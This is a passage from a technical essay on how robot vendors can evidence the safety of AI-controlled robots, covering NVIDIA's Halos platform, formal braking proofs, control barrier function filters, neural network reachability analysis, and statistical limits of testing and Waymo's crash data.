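A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. ISO/IEC began it as a single technical specification, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but deleted that project in May 2024 and is continuing the work as a series of documents. BSI says the series is meant to help developers use AI in safety functions by explaining the risks, the available methods and their limits. One part gives example applications. Experts on AI and on functional safety are writing the series together.

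NVIDIA, which has a leading role in this work, still called TS 22440 "upcoming" when it launched its robot safety products in 2026, before Agility unveiled Digit 5. A vendor that cites TS 22440 should therefore say which part and which draft or edition it used. EU law also regulates some safety components based on machine learning, regardless of the status of the series.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

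Halos for Robotics is a package of hardware, software and inspection services for robot makers, which NVIDIA describes in *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics*. Its main computer, IGX Thor, runs the AI models. IGX Thor also contains a "safety island", a processor that is physically isolated from the main one and has its own power supply and clock.

NVIDIA calls the safety island "SIL 3 capable", which means designers can use it in a safety function up to SIL 3 if the rest of the function also meets the requirements for that level. A robot with this computer does not necessarily have a SIL 3 stop function. The label is also no evidence of how often a network on the main processor misses a kneeling worker.

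Robot makers can have NVIDIA's inspection lab check whether they have integrated the components correctly. They then take the lab's certificate to an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland, which decides whether to certify the complete system. An American body has accredited the lab, and NVIDIA quotes the head of that body's parent organisation as saying that this confirms the lab's competence and impartiality. But NVIDIA owns the lab and sells the components, so certification by an outside body is stronger evidence.

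At the launch of Halos for Robotics, Agility was using the lab to inspect Digit's safety software and AI components before final certification. That inspection does not certify the robot. Component certificates also have limits, and NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* refers customers to the certification documents for the applicable configuration and scope. A buyer should ask for a certificate that covers the whole robot, including its person detection, in the intended operating conditions.

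Halos also includes software for cameras mounted around a workplace. A monitoring program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data. If the lights go out, for example, the system falls back on the robot's own safety functions. This could prevent some correlated misses, but the program may not flag a well-lit image of a pallet with a worker hidden behind it.

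In one of NVIDIA's examples, an autonomous forklift loads a trailer. Its onboard sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which slows it down or stops it. The camera system therefore switches off the onboard safety functions while the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept. The design makes the forklift more productive, but it also makes failing to detect a person more dangerous, because the same error can leave the onboard protection switched off.

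### Whether learned detection can be the only protection

Agility argues that developers can manage the risks of AI in safety functions by measuring how well a model performs, finding out when and why it fails, and telling users about the residual risk. It says developers should also watch for declining performance and unanticipated conditions after deployment.

There is a good case for this view. Conventional safety functions have failure rates too, and a camera with a learned detector might detect people whom a scanner at shin height misses. If a vendor could show that its detector misses a person in only a few encounters per million, it would be odd to reject it just because it contains a neural network.

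A person detector's miss rate measured at one site may not apply at another. A relay fails at much the same rate in two similar factories, but a detector may do worse in the one where workers wear dark overalls or often kneel. Updating the network can also change the rate.

Some developers therefore want protection that does not depend on AI alone. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. His company has a commercial interest in this distinction because its humanoid combines AI with a touch-sensitive skin and an independent safety control system. But Google DeepMind, which develops the AI models, takes a similar view. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect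 barrier.

Whether learned detection is enough on its own depends on what happens when it fails. If a weak arm fails to detect a person, the result may be a harmless bump. If the example humanoid walks into someone at full speed, the predicted force on the chest is more than three times the limit. Touch sensors would not prevent that first blow, because the robot needs about a second to stop. A safety filter would not help either if it got people's positions from the same detector. For this robot, the case for additional protection is convincing. It could walk more slowly wherever people may be present, or work behind a barrier until its vendor has good evidence about missed detections.

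Agility may soon have such evidence. The first Digit 5 robots were due to reach customers in December 2026, with wider deployment to follow after the company gathered operating and safety data, according to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. Injury reports alone would not be enough, because most people the robot fails to detect will probably step aside or pass at a safe distance. To count those misses, Agility needs a second way of detecting people, such as fixed cameras whose recordings staff can compare with the robot's detections.

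## What formal proofs about robots establish

A mathematical proof can cover every speed, distance and moment within a stated range, while a thousand successful tests show only that a robot stopped in time on those thousand occasions. A proof therefore seems better suited to supporting a claim that a robot cannot cause harm.

Any formal proof about a robot has three parts:

- **A model of the robot and its surroundings.** This might include how hard the robot can brake and how fast people walk.
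- **A property.** For example, the robot never touches an obstacle while it is moving.
- **A derivation of the property from the model.** A computer program usually checks every step.

The program checks only the derivation. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that formal verification can show that a model has no bugs of the specified kind, but not that the model is realistic.

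### A braking proof

Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall at speed v. At least once every T seconds, its controller decides whether to keep that speed or to brake at rate b. The robot stops in time if

v × T + v² / 2b ≤ d,

where d is the distance to the wall. The first term is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and the second is its braking distance. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres.

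To prove that the robot never hits the wall, however long it drives, engineers look for a statement that stays true whatever the controller decides. Here, the statement is that the robot always has at least its braking distance, v² / 2b, in front of it:

1. The statement is true at the start, by assumption.
2. The controller keeps the speed only if the condition above holds. The robot then travels at most v × T before the next decision, which leaves at least v² / 2b.
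3. If the controller brakes, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so the first never falls below the second.

Now suppose that spilled oil halves the braking rate. The robot now needs 0.6 metres to stop, but its controller still lets it drive at full speed until it is 0.35 metres from the wall, so it can hit the wall at about 0.7 metres per second. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the braking rate it assumes is too high for this floor.

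Engineers can include slippery floors in the model. Mitsch and colleagues used a program called KeYmaera to prove the safety of a family of controllers for wheeled robots, and one of their models allows the ground to reduce braking by any amount up to a stated limit. The table applies their formulas to the robot above, with one assumption changed in each row after the first.

| Assumption | Distance needed |
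|---|---|
| Constant speed, good floor, fixed obstacle | 0.35 m |
| The robot may accelerate at 1 m/s² before it reacts | 0.41 m |
| The floor may halve the braking rate | 0.60 m |
| The obstacle may approach at 1.6 m/s, like a walking person | 1.31 m |

Cautious assumptions make the robot slower. With only 0.35 metres to stop in, a robot that allows for half the normal braking rate may drive at no more than 0.74 metres per second, even when the floor is dry. Even the more cautious proof does not cover a floor that reduces the braking rate to a quarter, on which the robot needs 1.1 metres to stop from its original speed.

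Software can also check during operation whether the robot's movements still fit the model. Fulton and Platzer describe such monitors in *Safe AI for CPS* and use them to restrict a learning system to actions proved safe under the model. The guarantee holds only while the model is accurate. If the monitor detects a mismatch, their basic algorithm lets the system choose any action, because the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe.

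A monitor may detect the mismatch too late. On the oily floor, it might detect after 0.1 seconds of braking that the robot is slowing down too little. By then the robot is 0.16 metres from the wall and needs another 0.41 metres to stop.

### Collisions that a proof permits

Nobody can prove that a robot among people will never be in a collision, because someone can always walk into it. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer explain in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness* that researchers therefore tend to prove the robot is not to blame for a collision. A common property of this kind is passive safety, meaning the robot is standing still whenever a collision happens. The last row of the table is based on this property.

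Passive safety permits some behaviour that most people would call dangerous, such as stopping right in front of a moving train. A stricter property requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop, but proving it requires assumptions about how quickly they react and brake.

These proofs also leave out falls, because Mitsch and colleagues model wheeled robots as points on a flat surface. That may be good enough for a delivery cart, but not for the example humanoid.

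### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A learned policy is far more complicated than the controller in the braking proof. Engineers can put a safety filter between the policy and the motors to correct unsafe movements, so they don't need to prove anything about the policy itself.

Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a formula, h, that is positive when the robot is safely inside a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If the example robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a worker, h can be the distance between them minus 0.5 metres. The filter accepts only movements for which

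dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. With α = 1 per second, it may approach a stationary worker at 1.5 metres per second from two metres away but at only 0.5 from one metre away. At the limit it may not approach at all. If the condition always holds, h never falls below its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

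The filter replaces the policy's command with the nearest permitted one, a calculation that a computer can do many times a second. Suppose the robot is one metre from the worker, and the command would move it towards the worker at 1.4 metres per second and sideways at 0.3. The filter reduces the speed towards the worker to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the command would move the robot away from the worker, the filter doesn't change it. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) uses this method to keep a robot arm within its limits.

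The guarantee holds whatever the policy proposes, so it can survive retraining, but it depends on how accurately the robot carries out the filter's commands. If the robot's speed can differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.1 metres per second, the filter has to limit commands to 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.5. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tightens the limits for a heavy arm in this way, using an upper bound on the speed error that the proof then relies on.

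The robot's equations can be wrong as well. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) argues that the main problem for robot arms under unknown disturbances is that fixed safety constraints may not match how the arm moves. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests on a real humanoid of a filter designed to tolerate such errors. The filter's model used a mass of 96 kg, but the robot measured 102 kg on a scale. The experiments included balancing on one leg and avoiding obstacles under remote control. This is encouraging, but a humanoid that carries things has to cope with larger differences in mass. An 11 kg box adds 17% to the mass of the example robot.

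The filter can require movements that the robot's motors can't produce. The example robot can slow down by at most 1.4 metres per second every second. If the engineers choose α = 4, the filter lets it walk at full speed until it is 0.85 metres from the worker and then requires four times the braking it can deliver. The robot needs 0.7 metres to stop, so it stops 0.15 metres from the worker instead of 0.5. A smaller α prevents this by slowing the robot down earlier.

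No choice of α helps if the worker walks towards a robot that has its back to a conveyor. With α = 1, if a worker one metre away approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the robot must retreat at 1.1 metres per second, but the conveyor blocks it. *Not an Accident* (2026) explains that whether any permitted command satisfies a filter depends on the robot's state, its surroundings, the safety requirement and the limits of its motors, not on the command the policy proposes. It also criticises existing filters for working out only the next command, so they may react too late.

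According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a valid control barrier function can certify only states from which the robot can still stay safe. A formula that allows other states is, strictly, not a valid control barrier function for that robot. A vendor therefore has to show that its formula is valid for the robot's actual motors and for people who move, and that the filter has accurate data on where those people are.

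### Reachability analysis

Another method, reachability analysis, calculates every state that a robot could reach. Suppose a cart starts between 0 and 0.1 metres along a track and moves at between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. After one second, it must be between 0.9 and 1.2 metres along. This shows, without testing every combination of starting position and speed, that the cart cannot have hit a wall at 1.3 metres.

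When a neural network controls the cart, the analysis also has to bound the network's outputs. It calculates the lowest and highest possible output of each layer and uses these bounds to calculate those of the next. The bounds are often too wide. For example, a network might steer by subtracting the right wheel's speed from the left wheel's. If both speeds equal the same internal signal, which ranges from 0 to 1, the difference is always zero, but a simple calculation that treats the speeds separately allows anything from −1 to 1. Such errors grow with every layer and every time step.

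If the widened range contains no collision, the proof succeeds. If it does, the robot might really collide, or the collision might appear only because the bounds are loose. Engineers then divide the starting states into smaller cells and try again. They can also search for a starting state that leads to a collision. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that this search, called falsification, is good at finding bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none.

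### Replacing the camera with a model

Camera images make the analysis much harder because no simple equation gives the image a camera will record with the robot at a given position. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to generate an image from the robot's position and speed, then analyse a loop in which this network replaces the camera.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed image-based controllers for four simulated tasks, including braking a car and balancing a pole on a cart. The images were 96 by 96 pixels in greyscale. Judging by the layer sizes, each controller had about 37,000 parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. The analysis covered 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds for the pole and two seconds for the car. In the pole task, the best method left 8.18% of the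 starting states unresolved after 800 seconds of computing, compared with 21.88% for a simpler way of dividing the states.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analysed almost 12 seconds of emergency braking by a simulated car. The car started up to 60 metres from an obstacle, travelling at up to 30 metres per second. The researchers divided these situations into 10,000 cells and used images of 32 by 32 pixels.

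| Images | Proved safe | Failure found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The many failures do not mean that the controller was bad, because some starting situations leave any controller too little room. Even at full braking, the car needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, and by the same calculation roughly 32% of the starting situations are too close. The analysis separated these from the situations in which the car can stop, which a single success rate would not do. Almost all the unresolved colour cells were ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

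The results also show that a more accurate network can be harder to verify. In about 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues could verify 120 cells when the part of the controller that estimates distance had 98,000 parameters, but only 10 when it had 1.73 million. The smaller network's distance estimates were off by an average of 0.38 metres and the larger one's by 0.17. A vendor that chose the smaller network would have a stronger proof, but about a car that judges distances less accurately.

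A humanoid's policy is much larger still, often with billions of parameters. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 49 times as many values as each image in this study. A humanoid also has dozens of joints, whereas two numbers describe the state of the simulated car.

Even a complete analysis covers only the images that the substitute camera can generate. If it cannot generate a worker in dark overalls behind a pallet, the proof does not cover that case. Geng and colleagues found that replacing the original camera with their substitute changed the system's path by 0.07% to 0.8% of the possible range in three tasks and by 4.45% in the braking task, but the original camera was also simulated. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their image model to the camera it replaces.

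Researchers disagree about what the substitute for the camera should represent. Geng and colleagues generate one image for each state, because random variation without a physical meaning makes the bounds unnecessarily wide. Akinwande and colleagues object that this leaves out changes in lighting and weather, so they add adjustable inputs for such physical conditions. The second approach seems better for safety around people, because a proof that covers only one kind of lighting may not hold in a factory where daylight comes through the windows.

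A proof can also leave out the images. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method that proves a vehicle safe if its perception network's errors stay within certain bounds. The researchers then provide a statistical guarantee of how well the network stays within those bounds. This is more practical for large networks, but the overall claim is then about how often the system fails.

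### Can proofs rule out harm in general?

Some researchers hope that proofs can eventually protect people from much more capable AI systems. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark presents a plan he developed with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A person writes a specification, and a powerful AI system produces a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. People do not have to understand the tool or the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark says a proof checker needs only 350 lines of code. The plan aims to make harm impossible under the laws of physics, which even a superintelligent opponent cannot break.

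Tegmark proposes that an AI system should extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, because he does not expect anyone to verify large networks directly. His group did this with a network that had learned to add binary numbers, and proved that the resulting program adds all numbers correctly. Unlike addition, what a person looks like to a camera has no exact definition, so it is unclear what a proof about person detection would have to establish.

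Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes four levels: the property people want, the specification, the program and reality. For the example robot, these might be "never injure a worker", "stay 0.5 metres from every detected person", the filter's code and the machine on the factory floor. Any two levels can fail to match, and a proof that the code meets the specification rules out only one of these mismatches.

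Hatfield-Dodds also argues that using a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. In the oily floor example, proving the braking condition takes a few lines, but finding out how slippery a factory floor can get takes measurements and judgement.

Another objection is that even small language models, with a few billion parameters, are far too large to verify. The results on emergency braking support this. Hatfield-Dodds adds that proofs about such models are irrelevant if they ignore rounding errors in computer arithmetic. This criticism seems too strong for simple controllers, since an extra centimetre of braking distance would cover most rounding errors, but small errors can add up in a large network.

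Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, focuses on the specification. Young argues that no specification can completely capture an ambiguous concept such as harm, and expresses this as

I(O; I) < H(O).

H(O) measures the uncertainty about what counts as harm, and I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young relies on the data processing inequality, which establishes only that I(O; I) cannot exceed H(O). The strict inequality requires the further assumption that the specification leaves some ambiguity, so it mostly restates the problem rather than proving it.

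The difficulty of defining harm is still a problem for broad claims. People disagree about whether a robot harms a resident by refusing to hand over a second glass of wine. A claim that a joint cannot crush a finger leaves much less room for disagreement. Young recommends physical limits on speed, force and reach that work regardless of the software, like a circuit breaker. These limits can be set without defining harm, but they do not stop a humanoid from falling or handing someone the wrong tablets.

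Supporters of provable safety reply that engineers can design machines to be verifiable and choose narrow properties to prove, such as that a device cannot operate outside a certain area. This answer is convincing for an interlock or a speed limiter, but less so for a humanoid that follows spoken instructions, because the humanoid's usefulness comes from a learned policy that nobody designed to be verifiable. A verified filter around that policy is a reasonable compromise, but it can prevent only the harms that its formula describes.

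Driving may be one of the more feasible cases for formal proof. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car and ask how to verify them. Roads have lanes and right-of-way rules, which make it easier to define what a car should do. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer warn that blame is harder to assign in open spaces without lanes or such rules. A warehouse could mark separate lanes for robots and people, but few homes could do the same.

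### What changes when AI writes the proofs

AI systems have become very good at finding proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a programming language for writing and checking proofs.

AI systems that can prove new results in mathematics largely remove the objection that formal proofs take too much expert labour. No algorithm can settle every statement of the kind that Fulton and Platzer prove about robots, so they describe developers building such proofs through a mixture of manual work and automated search. An AI system of this kind can probably do much of the manual work. A vendor could then prove its braking condition again whenever it changes the robot's brakes or top speed.

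The computation needed to verify large networks is a separate problem. Akinwande and colleagues used most of their GPU-hours to calculate bounds for thousands of cells, and a better proof writer would not by itself make those calculations faster. AI systems might find faster methods, but that would be a new result about neural networks, which the proofs in pure mathematics do not establish.

Better proofs do not make the model of the robot more accurate. Someone still has to measure the floor, the brakes and the camera's delay, and check that the robot on sale is the one in the model. Theorems about prime numbers need no such checks, because mathematicians define the objects they study.

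If AI writes the statement to be proved as well as the proof, the statement needs more attention. A controller that never moves the robot satisfies "the robot never hits anything while moving". To rule out such useless solutions, Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robots can reach a goal. Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice. If a model's assumptions include a braking rate that is at least 2 and also at most 1, every conclusion follows from them, including that the robot is safe, and the proof checker will accept the proof. People can leave the derivation to the computer, but they should read the assumptions and the property and confirm that at least one realistic situation satisfies them.

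### Bugs in verified software

Studies of ordinary software show where errors can remain after a successful proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate groups of servers and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were in the code that connected the verified part to the operating system, the network or stored files. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are the rules by which the servers cooperate.

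Yang and colleagues (2011) had found a similar pattern in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. The researchers tested several compilers with randomly generated programs, including CompCert, which had a formally verified core. They found errors in a part of CompCert that its developers had not verified, and that its model of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. But the verified core had none of the translation errors that they found in the corresponding part of every other compiler.

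Both studies are good evidence for verification, because the proofs seem to have prevented the errors they covered, but they also warn of its limits. A verified filter is worth having for the example robot, but a buyer should expect the remaining errors to be in the parts around it. If the filter takes distances in metres and the camera software supplies millimetres, a worker half a metre away appears to be 500 metres away, and the filter lets the robot walk on at full speed. The proof would not reveal this mistake, but the first test with a dummy in the robot's path probably would.

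## What tests and operating hours can show

Tests and normal operation involve the whole robot and its surroundings, including the cameras, the floor and the code that a proof leaves out. But serious injuries are rare, so a robot can run for a long time without one and still be more dangerous than its vendor claims.

### The rule of three

Suppose a type of robot injures people at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each injury is independent of the others. The chance that n hours pass without an injury is then

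e^(−λn).

The chance of a clean record over n hours is 5% when the true rate λ is about 3/n, and lower if the rate is higher. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The true rate may be far below this bound, but the clean record alone does not establish that.

By September 2026, Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 operating hours, according to Claims Journal, which gave no injury count. Even with no injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate would be 3 / 65,000, or about 4.6 injuries per 100,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 robots each running 4,000 hours a year would cause about 185 injuries a year. The true figure is probably much lower, but the reasons to think so are the robots' design and the barriers around them, not the number of hours. The bound also applies only to work behind barriers.

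To show a rate of at most one injury per million hours, a vendor needs three million hours without an injury, or 46 times Agility's total. That is a year's work for 750 robots. If someone is injured during the test, the vendor can still support the claim, but it needs more hours:

| Injuries during the test | 95% upper bound after n hours | Hours needed to show one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
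| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |

The vendor should set the length of the test in advance. If the vendor keeps extending the test until the result looks good, the calculated bound is too low.

The rule also assumes constant conditions. If people were nearby during only 1% of three million hours, only 30,000 hours count as evidence about work near people, and the bound for that work is one injury per 10,000 hours. The rule further assumes that every injury is reported. If staff report only half of all injuries, three million hours without a report support a bound of two injuries per million hours instead of one. Finally, the rule assumes that the robot stays the same throughout, which is rarely true of a machine that receives software updates.

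### Injury rates and failure rates

Performance levels are also rates per hour, but of failures of one safety function, not of injuries. In the earlier example, a stop function at the limit for PL d failed four times a year in a fleet of 1,000 robots and caused 0.16 collisions, or one for every 25 failures. If the function failed ten times as often as PL d allows, we would expect about 1.2 such collisions in three million hours, with a 30% chance of none. Three million hours without an injury would therefore be weak evidence that the function meets PL d.

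A reliable stop function does not guarantee a low injury rate, since missed detections, falls and dropped boxes can injure people even if the stop function never fails. Staff can measure how often the stop function fails by testing it every shift, but the vendor has to count injuries from every cause to measure the injury rate.

### Very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours to failure. On average, testing a single unit until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 units until the first one failed would take 114 years. The two NASA researchers concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates.

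Aviation needs these rates because its fleets are large. Even if a critical system fails once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

The argument applies only partly to robots. Butler and Finelli considered failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour in systems so expensive that developers could rarely test more than ten. A fleet of 1,000 robots runs four million hours a year, so nine months of operation could support an upper bound of one injury per million hours. But a bound of one injury per 100 million hours would take 75 years.

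Developers who fix each bug and extrapolate the improvement may still need an impractical amount of running time to reach the one-in-a-billion target. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after programmers had removed one bug, but on only 0.08% after they had removed six. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target once they had removed 23, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running time.

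Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the remaining faults show up less often and are harder to find. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure grew almost fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total amount of testing grew almost twelvefold.

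They also calculate that, after a period without failures, an observer who started with no opinion about the failure rate should give even odds that the system will run for as long again without one. If Agility's 65,000 hours were free of injuries, such an observer would give even odds that the next 65,000 would be too, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would complete those hours in about six days. Knowledge of the design can justify more confidence. But someone who concludes after only 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably run for a million hours without failure must have more or less believed this beforehand.

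A vendor may try to avoid long tests by using two systems and multiplying their failure rates. If two programs each fail once per 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, even though the true rate would be 1,000 times the calculated one. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

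According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Evidence from driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, using American accident rates from 2013 for comparison.

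| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

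The first row follows from the rule of three. For the last row, Kalra and Paddock required an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety with regard to deaths and injuries by test driving alone before selling the cars.

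Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven enough miles to show how its injury crash rate compares with that of human drivers on the streets it uses. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

The human figure is several times Kalra and Paddock's national rate, which works out to 0.77 injuries per million miles. Waymo's benchmark covers city streets without freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and counts every vehicle involved in a crash. Waymo also raises the benchmark to allow for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison seems reasonable, but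 a claim of "fewer injuries than humans" depends heavily on which humans and which roads the vendor chooses.

Independent researchers reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the American road safety institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. In Austin, their rate of such crashes was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's average human rate, that distance would bring two or three crashes, too few for the Austin figure to mean much.

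IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because American companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. Buyers likewise can't calculate a robot's injury rate if the vendor publishes injuries but not operating hours.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on these streets, but it also shows that they can be involved in crashes that injure people. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes, of which about three caused serious injury or death. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and 88 of them were front-to-rear collisions, in which another driver may have hit the Waymo. Waymo says deaths are still too rare to compare separately.

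A good record on city streets also provides little evidence about safety on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the agency called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had allowed them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

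Waymo's indefinite halt to freeway rides was its second that year, so whatever the company changed after the first was not enough. The halt also followed a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

The agency's stated reason was that the cars had entered construction zones, and an injury count includes such events only if someone is hurt. The cars can therefore have a low injury rate on city streets and still be dangerous in construction zones.

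### Simulation and deliberate faults

Developers can stage rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 of the robot's encounters with workers was difficult, for instance because the worker was half hidden behind a pallet. The vendor would need three million encounters without a miss in normal operation to show that the robot misses at most one worker per million encounters. Alternatively, the vendor could stage 3,000 difficult encounters with a dummy. If the robot detects the dummy every time, the upper bound is one miss per 1,000 difficult encounters. Since only one encounter in 1,000 is difficult, difficult encounters would then account for at most one miss per million encounters overall.

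This method needs a thousandth as many encounters, but the vendor has to know how often difficult conditions occur and stage them realistically. The vendor also needs separate evidence about ordinary encounters.

A simulator can run many more tests, but only of situations that its developers have included. Suppose the robot detects the worker in all of one million simulated encounters, which gives an upper bound of three misses per million. If one real encounter in 10,000 involves something the simulator lacks, such as an unusual reflection, and the robot misses the worker in half of those cases, it misses at least 50 workers per million real encounters.

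Waymo had driven too few miles to study deaths directly, so it used simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but such reconstructions cannot include the kinds of crash that only a computer would cause. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as a supplement to driving, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

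Engineers can also create faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. They might unplug a sensor, delay a message or freeze the main computer while the example robot is carrying a box, then check that the robot still sits down safely. If it responds correctly to 300 randomly chosen faults, the rule of three supports a claim that it handles at least 99% of faults of that kind. These tests do not show how often faults occur in service or how the robot responds to a kind of fault that nobody thought to include.

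### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have injured someone but did not, such as the robot walking past a worker it had not detected. Near misses are more frequent than injuries, so a vendor can learn from them sooner. In the earlier example, the fleet fails to detect a worker once every 1,700 hours on average, but it hits one only once every 170,000 hours.

To estimate the number of injuries from the number of near misses, the vendor has to know how many injuries occur per near miss. That ratio may rise if the robots later walk faster or work in narrower aisles, even if the number of near misses stays the same.

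Near-miss reports are also hard to interpret, because a fall in their number may mean that the robots have improved or that staff have stopped filling in the form. Automatic recording helps, but recording missed detections requires separate sensors, such as the fixed cameras mentioned earlier.

Driverless cars are well ahead of humanoids in this respect. According to Koetsier, Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind in building systems that let a fleet learn from unexpected situations and failures. iMerit sells data services, so it has a commercial interest here, but the gap in published evidence is large. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes and the miles driven in each city, whereas Agility gives no such breakdown of its 65,000 total hours.

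### How updates affect earlier evidence

Strictly, a clean record applies only to the version of the robot that produced it. Suppose a vendor with 1,000 robots updates their software every month, and the fleet runs each version for a total of about 333,000 hours. Even if no one is injured, that is only enough to support an upper bound of about nine injuries per million hours for that version. To support a bound of one per million hours before the next update, the vendor would need 9,000 robots and still no injuries.

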